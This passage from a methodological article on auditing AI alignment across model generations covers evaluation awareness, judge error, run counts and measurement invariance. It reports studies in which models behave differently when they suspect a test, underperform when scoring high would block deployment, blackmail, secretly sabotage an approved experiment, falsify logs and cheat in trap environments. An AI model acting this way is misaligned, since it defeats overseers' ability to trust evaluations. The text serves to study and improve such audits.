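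The formula also treats the two rates as fixed properties of the model, but awareness may depend on what the model is inclined to do. For example, a model might consider the harmful option in 40 of 100 runs and only then check whether it is being tested. In 20 of those runs it becomes suspicious and holds back, and in the other 20 it goes ahead. It therefore misbehaves in 20 of the 80 runs without suspicion, or 25%, but would misbehave in 40% of runs if nothing ever made it suspicious. The rate among unaware runs is too low because it excludes half of the runs in which the model considered the harmful option.

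Some evidence suggests that a model's incentives affect how often it reasons about being tested. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a March 2026 OpenAI post by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, describes two versions of a question-answering test with nearly identical wording. Both tell the model that it is in an evaluation. In one version, scoring above a threshold would block the model's deployment, which gives it a reason to underperform. In the other, scoring below the threshold would block it. During training, reasoning about the evaluation became significantly more common only in the version with a reason to underperform.

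Awareness also depends on the scenario, and Souly and colleagues separate two sources of it. The *environment* can look artificial, for example because a simulated tool returns implausible output, or the *task* can arouse suspicion because nobody would normally entrust it to a model. They built a simulation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran ordinary coding tasks in it, and asked models to tell these runs from real usage. The best model, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right only 62% of the time. The models could still pick out the sabotage scenarios, which ran in the same simulation, so the tasks themselves aroused suspicion.

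Suspicion that comes from the task does not always invalidate the result. Souly and colleagues point out that models given the same tasks in deployment will be suspicious there too, so the test will still represent their behaviour. The result is distorted when suspicion differs between the audit and deployment. OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen measured this difference for six models, in a study described by Infobae. The models' reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of comparable runs from real coding work.

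### Awareness across model sizes, training and generations

The claim that evaluation awareness grows with scale comes largely from Chaudhary, Su and colleagues' *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025). They studied 15 models from four families, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. For each layer of each model, they built a probe from the difference in internal activations between test-like and deployment-like prompts, then checked how well it separated the two kinds of prompt in another dataset. The best probes performed better in larger models, and the researchers describe the trend as a power law.

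The trend with model size is less certain than this suggests. The analysis excluded the Qwen models, which did not show the increase with size, because their results were anomalous. It also compared models by their best layer, which favors larger models because they have more layers to choose from. Finally, a probe shows that the information is present inside the model, but the model may not use it when choosing an action.

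Evidence from more recent models supports the same conclusion. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models full transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random deployment transcript. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three closed-model families. From oldest to newest, OpenAI's models scored 0.78, 0.80 and 0.83, and Anthropic's scored 0.76, 0.88 and 0.89.

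Part of the Anthropic increase may reflect model size, since the comparison runs from a small Haiku model to a large Opus. Li and colleagues also found that which model produced the deployment transcripts explained 11.25% of the variance in ratings and could reorder the rankings. The consistent direction within families is therefore more convincing than the exact gaps. This trend still concerns an ability that models show when asked, which a model may have without thinking about evaluation during a run.

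Awareness can also rise within a single training run, even when nobody trains for it. OpenAI and Apollo Research compared early and late checkpoints from a part of o3's training that rewarded the model for solving capability tasks, before it had received any safety training. On alignment evaluations, the share of runs in which the model said it was in such an evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%. That share stayed at zero on capability evaluations, so the rise was specific to alignment evaluations. Safety training can have a similar effect. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which stated awareness rose from 20% to 80% over training.

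If stated awareness can increase tenfold between two checkpoints of one model, an auditor can't assume that it stays the same between two generations. It can also fall. In the sabotage tests by Souly and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with reasoning. The later Opus 4.5 preview did so in only 12.7% and 17.1%. When the researchers asked directly, however, the preview was slightly better than Sonnet at distinguishing the sabotage tests from real use, by 2 to 3 percentage points in some settings. An auditor who counted only spontaneous mentions would conclude that the newer model was less aware, but it may just have mentioned its awareness less often.

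Other work supports distinguishing these quantities. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) uses experiments with 37 open models to argue that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness the researchers measured. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Nayan and colleagues that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it vary independently.

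For the latest Claude models, Anthropic has tried to measure test awareness that affects behaviour, whether or not the model states it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the figures from the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card. An investigator model with access to the audited model's internal states reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

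These percentages can't serve as w in the formula, because they leave out runs in which the model recognised a test and acted as it would have anyway. As cheema complains, the system card also gives little indication of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Awareness influenced more choices in the newer model, but a reader can't correct its misbehaviour rate for this. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being evaluated so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

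### Which way recognition shifts behaviour

Several studies find that models behave better when they suspect they are being tested. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's 2025 study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed much more often when it believed the situation was real. This comparison doesn't show that the belief caused the difference, because runs in which the model says the situation is real may differ in other ways. Experiments that edit a model's reasoning provide stronger evidence. Hobbhahn reports that covert misbehaviour increased when researchers removed reasoning about evaluation from a transcript and decreased when they inserted it.

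*SayDo* (2026), a robot-control benchmark, found a similar association on hazardous tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning showed suspicion of a test and in 39% of the others. Two other open-weight models also acted more safely when their reasoning showed suspicion. In one episode, though, a model's reasoning showed suspicion of a test and considered that refusing an order to pour a substance might be correct. The model then reasoned that "the eval probably wants the pour done" and poured.

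Recognition can also make results worse. Hsu and Arnesen studied a test called "Respect warnings", in which success means heeding warnings that come up during a task. All six models did 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points worse in the test than in comparable real work. The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered. Runs that guessed correctly succeeded 61.3% of the time, while runs that guessed the test was about resisting prompt injection, in which malicious text poses as an instruction, succeeded 22.8% of the time. A model that makes the second guess has a reason to ignore the warnings it should heed. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test and real cases only approximately, and six models are a small sample.

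Li and colleagues mention that a model could also behave badly because it realises that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. In the formula, the rate if aware is then higher than the rate if unaware, so growing awareness makes a newer model look worse. If those rates are 30% and 20%, an increase in awareness from 10% to 60% raises the observed rate from 21% to 26%.

Some results show little difference in behavior between runs where a model mentions a possible test and runs where it doesn't. In a scenario from Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro works as a research agent and objects to an experiment that its team has approved. It said that the situation might be an evaluation in 12 of 20 runs, more often than any other model. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. With so few runs, there could still be a substantial effect in either direction.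 *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention a test.

In o3, awareness and misbehaviour sometimes moved together. OpenAI tracked a broader category it calls *metagaming*, which is reasoning about grading or oversight from outside the scenario's story. In a test of log falsification, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs between the late checkpoint and the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In the version of the question-answering test that rewarded underperformance, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. The log result may be a real improvement, but OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model had learned to stop stating this reasoning.

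The effect of recognition can therefore differ between items in one suite, and the most relevant evidence suggests that it can also differ between model generations. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) compared two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable in an environment that offered an obvious way to cheat. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34%. When the models were told, in one line at the top of the prompt, that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rates were 53% and 7%. Cheating therefore fell by 23 points between versions without the line and by 46 points with it.

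Percentages near zero can distort such comparisons, so log-odds are more useful, since the two-parameter item model is linear on that scale. The added line reduces the log-odds of cheating by about 0.16 for Fable 5.1 and 1.92 for Fable 5.2. If the line only made the item easier by the same amount for every model, these shifts would be equal, however much safer Fable 5.2 is. So either the line affects the two versions differently, or it makes the item nearly three times as discriminating. Two models are too few to decide between these explanations.

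The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers one line in one environment. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a separate task that had exploitable flaws but was not a deliberate trap. In peralice's judgement, the model lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5. If that is right, the improvement is smaller than the very low cheating rates on recognisable traps suggest.

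### Reviewing a scenario before reusing it

Before giving an old scenario to a newer model, a reviewer can check whether the older and newer models understand it, separately from whether they believe it. The reviewer asks each model, in a fresh conversation, to read the material and explain what will happen if it does nothing, which actions are open to it, and whose instructions it must follow. If only the newer model identifies the harmful option, the older model's good score is weak evidence of its disposition. If the models disagree about whose instructions to follow, the scenario's author should specify whose take priority and treat the revised scenario as a new item.

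The reviewer should also look for outdated details, such as old dates, product names and claims about successor models, and for obstacles whose only purpose is to force a bad choice. According to Infobae, OpenAI finds that more powerful models more easily notice such obstacles, synthetic data and inconsistent tool output, so an environment that convinced one generation may not convince the next.

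Auditors should ask models whether the scenario is a test only outside the scored runs. *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a study of agents that receive criminal instructions, added a sentence asking models to say whether they were in an evaluation, and some models took that sentence as a sign that they were. For the scored runs, auditors should report the overall rate of misaligned action, how often each model mentioned a test, and how it behaved in runs with and without such mentions.

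## Collecting the responses: which models, how many runs, which judge

After reviewing the items, the auditor has to run them on enough models to test whether they work the same way in both generations. The tests need a table with one row per respondent, one column per item and a scored response in each cell. An invented audit with ten runs per cell might give these counts of safe responses:

| Respondent | Generation | Flawed proof | Blackmail | Pushback |
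|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | older | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| Model B | older | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Model C | newer | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| Model D | newer | 9 | 10 | not run |

Such a table is a *response matrix*. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of Truong and Koyejo's textbook, a cell can hold a 0 or 1, a proportion, or nothing if the model never received the item. Gaps often follow a pattern. In the matrix for LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark with 72 models and 1,055 problems, 88.8% of the cells have entries, because older models received earlier, smaller sets of problems. An alignment suite develops the same gaps when auditors retire old items and write new ones. An item that only one generation answered can't be tested for invariance across generations, so it is worth running the whole suite on older models while they are still available.

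The auditor should also keep a separate record of each run, including its transcript, configuration and judge. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined how researchers compare the success rates of attacks on AI systems. They found that faulty comparisons often can't be repaired without detailed logs, so they had to run new experiments.

### What can fill a row

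An auditor who needs more rows has four places to look.

| Candidate | What it adds | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models | Differences in training and disposition | Few exist, and many are related |
| Checkpoints of one model | Changes over the course of training | Usually only the developer has them, and neighbouring ones are very similar |
| Configurations of one model | The effect of settings, tools or instructions | The underlying model stays the same |
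| Repeated runs of one model | A more precise rate for that model | No new respondent at all |

Running the same model at several sampling settings is an easy way to add configurations, but it added little variation in θ in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested 61 configurations of 16 base models on harmful requests in ten languages. Most of the models were run at four settings of temperature and a related sampling parameter, which control how random the output is. The estimated θ of two configurations of the same model differed by 0.044 on average, while that of configurations of different models differed by 0.465, even though the researchers only compared different models whose overall jailbreak rates were within one percentage point. The intraclass correlation was 0.997, so nearly all the variation in θ lay between base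 models.

A standard formula for clustered samples converts this into an effective number of respondents. If N rows fall into clusters of size m, and rows in a cluster correlate at ρ, the effective number is roughly

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With N = 61, m = 3.8 and ρ = 0.997, the effective sample size is 16. Treating the 61 rows as independent would make the standard errors about half as large as they should be. Zhang and colleagues refitted their model on the 16 base models alone and got almost the same ranking.

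Changing the instructions may not help much either. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, a 2026 study of language models that stand in for students, reports that the results stay within a narrow band even when prompts shift the models' behaviour. A configuration gets its own row if it changes behaviour substantially, as switching reasoning on or off might. The auditor then has to use the same configurations in both generations.

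### What repeated runs can and cannot do

Repeated runs are easier to obtain from a model than from a person, who would remember the question. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, note that a fixed model can answer the same prompt in separate sessions, so its answers are approximately independent. They write that these repeats reduce noise but do not add respondents, and that the precision of an item's estimated difficulty and discrimination depends mainly on how many distinct models answered it.

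A thousand runs of one model estimate one point on the item curve very precisely, but curves of any discrimination, steep or flat, can pass through that point, so only responses from models at other values of θ can narrow down the curve.

A numerical example shows how quickly extra runs stop helping. Suppose that models in the newer generation have an average safe rate of 70% on some item, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between models. An auditor who samples N models and runs each k times estimates the generation's average with a standard error of

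√((0.04 + 0.17/k) / N).

The 0.04 is the variance between models, and the 0.17 is the average variance of a single run. With six models, the standard error is about 19 points with one run per model, 10 points with ten and 8 points with a hundred. Further runs barely reduce it. Using twelve models with ten runs each brings it below 7 points and takes 120 runs in total, compared with 600 for six models with a hundred runs each.

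*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) reports on nine models that completed seven psychological questionnaires five times each in Chinese and in English. Each model's repeated answers were so similar that the researchers could identify the model from them. Treating the 45 runs per language as 45 respondents would therefore count each model five times.

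If an auditor has only one model per generation, many runs can still show that one item changed far more than the others. But the auditor can't tell whether that change is typical of the generation or specific to that model. The change also may not violate invariance, since responses to an item with high discrimination change more for the same rise in θ.

Some repetition is still necessary, because a model that behaves safely 70% of the time has a 30% chance of scoring 0 in a single run. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this randomness obscures real differences by simulating responses from models that differed on a single trait. They used principal component analysis, whose first component is the weighted combination of items that captures the most variation between rows. With only one trait, this component should ideally have captured nearly all the variance. It captured 24% with one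 run per cell, 73% with ten, and over 85% with thirty. They settled on ten runs as a compromise between accuracy and cost.

Another suite will give different percentages from that simulation. Single runs also affect item response models less than principal component analysis, because item response models treat each response as partly random. Even so, the simulation shows why both generations need the same number of runs. If an auditor combines one archived run per item for the older models with ten for the newer ones, the newer generation will appear to have a much clearer structure even if nothing has changed.

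The auditor also has to decide how to combine the runs in a cell. They can use the proportion of safe runs or record whether the model misbehaved at least once. The second measure depends heavily on the number of runs. If a model misbehaves in 2% of runs, the chance of at least one failure is 18% in ten runs and 64% in fifty.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published comparison of two jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to comply with harmful requests, had used different numbers of attempts. One method had a success rate of 0.89, based on the best of 392 responses to each prompt, and the other had a rate of 0.31, based on a single response. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. The researchers also gave Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in an earlier evaluation, a set of unmodified harmful prompts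 50 times each at a high temperature. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the prompts. The best jailbreak in that evaluation had reached 88%, also with about 50 attempts but with a different judge. An audit should therefore compare the proportion of safe runs, or at least use the same number of attempts for both generations.

### How many models, and how closely related

Separate models are not independent either. Models from one developer often share training data and methods, and sometimes descend from the same earlier model, so a quirk in one is likely to appear in others. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) compared models by developer on a safety benchmark in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*. They warn that models from the same developer are not independent examinees, which may have inflated the differences they found between developers. Takayama and Shimizu make the same point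 about their standard errors, which assume that different models respond independently.

Suppose an audit includes 30 models, six from each of five developers, and that models from the same developer correlate at 0.5. The formula for clustered samples gives an effective sample size of 30/3.5, or between eight and nine independent models. Nobody seems to have established this correlation for alignment items, and it could well differ between items.

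The choice of developers matters even more than their number. If the older group consists mostly of OpenAI models and the newer group mostly of Anthropic models, a difference between generations may be a difference between developers. It is better to take both groups from the same developers, so that the auditor can compare each newer model with its predecessors. If an item shifts in the same direction at four or five developers, the shift probably comes from something newer models have in common. If it shifts at only one, a change in that developer's training is a more likely explanation. The auditor should also fix the boundary between the generations before looking at the responses, since moving it afterwards can make a shift appear or disappear.

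Capability researchers have far more models to work with than safety researchers. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) used between 3,467 and 4,680 models to estimate the item parameters of five benchmarks. Stanford AIMS Lab lists response matrices for safety benchmarks that cover only 18 models for JailbreakBench and 28 for the security items of AgentDojo. Stewart and colleagues had 81 models, but only 21 from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic. They required at least eight models per developer, which they describe as a pragmatic rule, not a validated minimum.

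There is no established minimum to replace it. Takayama and Shimizu cite simulations by Jiang and colleagues (2026), who found two obstacles to reliable estimates for AI models: there are few models relative to the number of items, and the models' abilities are not normally distributed. Many estimation methods assume a normal distribution, but a pool of recent models may contain a large cluster of very safe ones and a few outliers. Stewart and colleagues, citing Botter's (2026) list of eight open problems with treating benchmarks as measuring instruments, say it remains open whether group-specific item estimates, anchor item selection and uncertainty calculations work for small groups of related models. A comparison of generations has all these problems, and usually has fewer models per group than Stewart and colleagues had.

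An auditor can at least find out whether the available models would suffice in a favourable case. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* describes a parameter recovery study, and its procedure (2026) carries over to audits:

1. Fit the item response model to the real table.
2. Treat the estimates as the truth and use them to generate a new, artificial table of the same size.
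3. Fit the model again to the artificial table and compare the new estimates with the ones that produced it.
4. Repeat this many times and report the typical error.

For an audit, it makes sense to simulate tables of responses, add a known shift to a few items in the newer generation, and count how often the planned tests detect it. The simulated models should come in families, because independent models would make the results look too good. If the tests miss a one-unit shift in most of the simulated tables, then finding no shift in the real table is very weak evidence that there is none.

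### Items that nearly every model passes

Even with a large and varied set of models, an auditor can't estimate an item's difficulty well if almost none of them fail it. In the invented table, both newer models gave the safe response to the blackmail item in all ten runs. Any large enough gap between θ and the item's difficulty would produce that result, so the auditor can't estimate the difficulty for the newer generation or compare it with the difficulty for the older one.

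This condition, known as *saturation*, sets in gradually. In the two-parameter model, one response provides a²P(1 − P) of information about θ, where P is the probability of a safe response. The information is greatest at P = 0.5 and about 13 times smaller at P = 0.98. If 20 newer models each have a 98% chance of passing an item, there is a two-in-three chance that running each model once will produce no failures.

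Saturation is common in safety benchmarks. Stewart and colleagues examined HELM Safety, a suite from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, and considered four datasets that might measure how readily a model refuses harmful requests. On three of them (SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and the harmful part of XSTest), the average pass rate was between 0.92 and 0.94, and almost every model passed almost every item. Only HarmBench, at 0.67, had enough variation to analyze individual items. At a pass rate of 0.93, an average item has five or six failures among 81 models. If those failures all come from older models, a statistical test can show almost nothing about how the item works in newer ones.

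Stewart and colleagues point out that a saturated dataset may still measure weaker models well. An item can therefore be informative about the older generation but useless for the newer one, which is a problem when comparing the two. Because its pass rate rises to nearly 100% in the newer group, such an item looks like the clearest evidence of progress in the suite, but nobody can check its invariance.

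More runs help only if the newer models sometimes fail, and even then many are needed. An auditor needs roughly 2,300 runs of each model to distinguish a misbehaviour rate of 2% from one of 1% with the usual 80% power. It is usually more efficient to add less safe models to the newer group, such as open-weight models with lighter safety training. This works only if the added models interpret the item in the same way as the others, which a smaller or weaker model may not. Otherwise the auditor has to write harder items of the same type and list the saturated ones separately, noting that the newer models did well on them but that their invariance is untested.

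### The judge as part of the instrument

A cell in the table records how a judge scored the response, and judges make mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues show what these mistakes do to a comparison. Let α be the true misbehaviour rate. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of misbehaviour that the judge detects, and the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of safe responses that it wrongly counts as misbehaviour. The expected rate that an audit reports is then

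E(rate) = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α).

In their example, two systems each misbehave in half of all cases, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly, but the expected rates are 0.46 for one system and 0.60 for the other. When α is 0.5, an accuracy of 0.8 means that TPR − FPR = 0.6, and the expected rate is half of TPR + FPR. These imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 for the first system, and a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 for the second. If the second system were the older generation and the first the newer, an auditor would report a fall of 14 percentage points between two models that misbehave equally often, and checking the judge's accuracy on each model would not reveal the error because the accuracy is the same for both.

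Keeping the judge fixed across generations is necessary for a fair comparison but not sufficient. Newer models write differently, and the judge may be more or less accurate on their style. Chouldechova and colleagues cite several cases. Two judges, one rule-based and one using GPT-4, often misclassified a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely did so with other models. In another study, attack success rates fell as responses got longer, plausibly because the judge's errors depended on length. Other research found that models used as judges favour their own output.

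Even when a judge agrees closely with human evaluators, switching to another judge can change the measured gap between models. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as their judge, and two human evaluators agreed with it on 93.2% and 96.6% of 300 responses. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored the same material, the jailbreak rate rose from 6.60% to 9.74% for GPT-4o mini and from 2.84% to 3.60% for DeepSeek's chat model. Zhang and colleagues call such shifts small, and they are in percentage points, but changing the judge alone widened the gap between the two models from 3.8 to 6.1 points.

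Judge errors also distort single items. If P is the true probability of a safe response, the probability that the judge scores the response as safe is

(1 − TPR) + (TPR − FPR)·P.

With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, a perfectly safe model scores 70%, and a model that always misbehaves scores 10%. These limits compress the item curve, so the item seems to discriminate less than it does. With the other pair of error rates, the limits are 84% and 24%. An item that works identically in both generations would then appear to have two different curves.

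### Correcting for the judge's errors

An auditor who knows the error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

α = (rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

The correction gives the right rate for both systems in the example, since (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 both equal 0.5. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It requires separate error rates for each generation, and Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for every system. Both require a validation sample from each system, in which people independently decide which responses are misbehaviour.

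These samples have to be large. If the auditor has 1,000 scored runs per system, and people have checked 100 true cases of misbehaviour and 100 safe responses from each, the 95% margin of error on the corrected difference between the two systems is about 15 percentage points. That is as large as the false improvement the correction was meant to remove. With 1,000 checked responses of each kind per system, the margin is still about 8 points. Without correction, the margin would be about 4 points, but the estimated difference would be biased.

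Finding 100 true cases may be impossible for a model that rarely misbehaves. If 2% of its responses are misbehaviour, people would have to read about 5,000 randomly chosen responses. Zhang and colleagues' validation sample contained 100 responses from each of three models, and at DeepSeek's jailbreak rate, only about three of DeepSeek's 100 would have been harmful. The sample is large enough to estimate overall agreement, but three harmful responses are too few to give a useful estimate of how much of DeepSeek's misbehaviour the judge missed. The correction can even give a negative rate, for instance if the judge flags 1% of the newer model's responses and its estimated false positive rate is 2%.

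When rates are low, sampling by the judge's verdict is more practical. Suppose the judge flags 30 of 1,000 runs. People read all 30 and confirm 12. They also read 300 of the 970 unflagged runs and find one case the judge missed, which suggests about three among all 970. The estimated rate is then about 15 in 1,000, or 1.5%, half the judge's 3%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the missed cases. One case in 300 is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 1.8%, which would mean about 18 missed cases and a true rate of 3%. Only reading more unflagged runs would narrow this range.

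All these corrections treat the human verdict as the truth, so the auditor has to write down what counts as misbehaviour before anyone labels a response. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten prompts from an earlier study that tested whether models would break OpenAI's rules on political activities. They judged that one would clearly violate the rules if the model complied, seven were borderline, and two were harmless. The earlier study had reported its highest attack success rates, over 0.80 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in this category. Sycophancy raises the same difficulty, because the experts Ye and colleagues surveyed disagreed widely about particular behaviours. Two people should label each response without knowing which model generation it came from, and the estimate of uncertainty should include their disagreements.

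The judge's errors may also be concentrated on a few items, and a validation sample spread over the whole suite won't show this. Few auditors can afford to label a separate sample for every item in each generation. They can instead reserve part of the labelling budget for the items that later tests flag, and check whether the judge caused the differences before attributing them to the models.

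## Testing whether the whole suite has the same structure in both generations

Once the table of responses is complete, the auditor can test all the items together. The standard tool is multi-group factor analysis, which extends the earlier equation for one item to a whole suite and gives each generation its own parameters:

x = τ_g + Λ_g ξ + ε

Here x is the list of one model's scores on all the items, ξ is its standing on one or more latent traits, and g is its generation. The intercepts τ_g (written as α in the earlier equation), the loadings Λ_g and the remainder ε have the same meanings as before. Higher scores mean safer behaviour.

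Nobody observes ξ, so the analyst fits the model to the averages and covariances of the scores. If κ_g is a generation's average trait level, Φ_g the covariance of its traits and Θ_g the variance of the remainders, the model implies

average scores = τ_g + Λ_g κ_g

covariances = Λ_g Φ_g Λ_g′ + Θ_g

Average item scores depend on both the intercepts and the trait levels. A trait has no natural zero or unit, so the analyst must set them, usually by giving the older generation a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Putting the newer generation on the same scale requires item parameters that are equal in both generations.

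### Pattern, loadings, intercepts

The analyst adds the restrictions one at a time and checks after each whether the model still fits.

The configural model only requires the same items to load on the same traits in both generations. Suppose that in older models four sycophancy items correlate with each other, and so do four misaligned-action items. In newer models, the items might instead group by whether they look staged or like ordinary work. The newer generation would then have no single trait that corresponds to the old sycophancy score. The auditor could still report the misbehaviour rate on each item, but could no longer claim that sycophancy as a whole had fallen.

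Passing this step is weak evidence that the suite measures the same thing in both generations. If newer models behave safely whenever they recognise a test, and some recognise tests better than others, their scores on all the items will correlate because of evaluation awareness. Both generations would then show one factor, but it would reflect safety in the older models and test recognition in the newer ones.

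The metric model also requires loadings to be equal across generations. A pushback item might have a loading of 0.8 among older models and 0.3 among newer ones, because whether newer models keep their answers depends more on how sure they are and less on deference. The auditor then can't compare how much models vary within each generation, or say that sycophancy and sabotage have become more closely linked. Average levels aren't comparable either. Even with equal intercepts, an older model is expected to score half a point higher on this item than a newer one when both have ξ = 1, and half a point lower when both have ξ = −1.

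The scalar model adds equal intercepts, which the analyst needs to estimate how far the newer generation's average trait level lies from the older one's. Consider an item scored from 1 to 5 with a loading of 0.8 and an intercept of 3.0. A model at ξ = 1 has an expected score of 3.0 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.8. If the intercept rises to 3.5 in the newer generation, a newer model at ξ = 1 has an expected score of 4.3. An auditor who assumes that the intercept is still 3.0 will infer a trait level of (4.3 − 3.0)/0.8, or about 1.6, and report a false gain of 0.6 standard deviations. If the scalar model fails, the auditor therefore cannot claim that the newer generation is safer on average.

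The scalar model can fit even when the intercepts have moved, as long as they moved in proportion to the loadings. For example, if an item with a loading of 0.8 becomes easier by 0.5 points, one with a loading of 0.4 becomes easier by 0.25 points, and the other items follow the same ratio, the item averages are the same as if the trait had risen by 0.625. The test detects only departures from this ratio, such as a shift of 0.5 points on both items.

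Some analysts also require each item's residual variance to be equal across generations, the stricter standard that Meredith wanted for tests in practical use. An audit can fail this requirement just because one generation had fewer runs per cell.

### Items scored 0 or 1

Many audit items have only two outcomes, and a straight line is a poor description of a probability. The usual solution is to assume a continuous tendency behind each response:

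x* = λξ + ε, with a safe response when x* exceeds a threshold ν.

The threshold ν plays the role of the intercept. Suppose λ = 0.8 and ε is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.6. A model at ξ = 0 responds safely half the time when ν = 0. If the threshold falls to −0.5 in the newer generation, an equally safe model responds safely about 80% of the time.

Binary scores carry less information than scores on a five-point scale. A low loading with little random variation and a high loading with a lot of it can produce the same responses, so the analyst can't test equal loadings separately without assuming that the random variation is the same in both generations. A common solution is to skip the metric step and hold loadings and thresholds equal across generations at the same time. If this model fits badly, the auditor knows that the items work differently but not whether the loadings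 or the thresholds are responsible. Storing the proportion of safe runs in each cell preserves more information, although a straight line again fits poorly when proportions are close to 100%.

### How much loss of fit is too much

Each restriction makes the fit worse, or at best leaves it unchanged. The classical check is a chi-square test of the difference between two successive models, but with many respondents it rejects trivial differences, and with few it misses large ones. Most researchers therefore look at the change in two indices. The comparative fit index, or CFI, compares the model's misfit with that of a baseline in which no items are related:

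CFI = 1 − (χ²_model − df_model) / (χ²_baseline − df_baseline)

The abbreviation df is short for degrees of freedom, and a value of 1 means no misfit beyond chance. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit per degree of freedom, so lower is better.

The usual limits come from simulations. Cheung and Rensvold proposed in 2002 that a fall in CFI of more than 0.01 should count against invariance. Chen (2007) added a limit of 0.015 for the rise in RMSEA, and recommended stricter limits of 0.005 and 0.010 for small or unequal samples. "Small" meant up to about 300 respondents, which is far more than the number of models in any alignment audit. These simulations also used continuous, normally distributed scores. Because the indices summarise the whole suite, one badly shifted item among forty may barely change them. An auditor would do better to reuse the simulated tables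 from the planning stage, without any added shifts, to see how much CFI falls when nothing has changed.

Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues (2025), in *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales*, provide a sequence to practise on. They had GPT-4o-mini impersonate 331 people in the United Kingdom and complete a 25-item questionnaire about their competence with information technology. Then they tested whether the questionnaire worked the same way for the simulated men and women:

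| Model | CFI | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Same pattern | .954 | |
| Equal loadings | .953 | −.001 |
| Equal intercepts | .932 | −.021 |
| Equal remainders | .931 | −.001 |

Invariance becomes doubtful at the intercepts, where the fall is twice the limit that Cipriani and colleagues adopted. The small change in the last row doesn't remove the doubt, because that model still holds the intercepts equal. Someone comparing the averages of these men and women would first have to find out which items had shifted. Cipriani and colleagues call the evidence for equal intercepts limited, but they count their hypothesis of invariance as supported and claim full invariance across gender in the abstract. They may have given weight to the final CFI, which is still above the 0.90 that researchers often accept for a single model.

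The other criteria disagree with CFI. Calculated from the published chi-square values, RMSEA rises by about 0.014 at the intercept step, which just passes. A rough chi-square comparison already rejects equal loadings (a difference of 37 on 19 degrees of freedom), although CFI barely changes at that step. An auditor who picks the criterion after seeing the results can largely choose the verdict.

The comparison between simulated and real respondents failed at an earlier step. CFI fell from .953 to .937 with equal loadings and to .906 with equal intercepts, so even equal loadings are doubtful. All the simulated people came from one model given different instructions, so these tests illustrate how to read the indices but give an audit no evidence about differences between models.

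Small drops in CFI are not enough to show that groups share the same structure if the first model fits badly. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) reports that its questionnaire's CFI never fell by more than .002 when students were grouped by gender, by whether their parents had gone to university, or by field of study. That is strong evidence of equal loadings and intercepts, but the initial CFI was only .896 to .905, so the fit of the five-factor structure was borderline.

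### Rising intelligence scores

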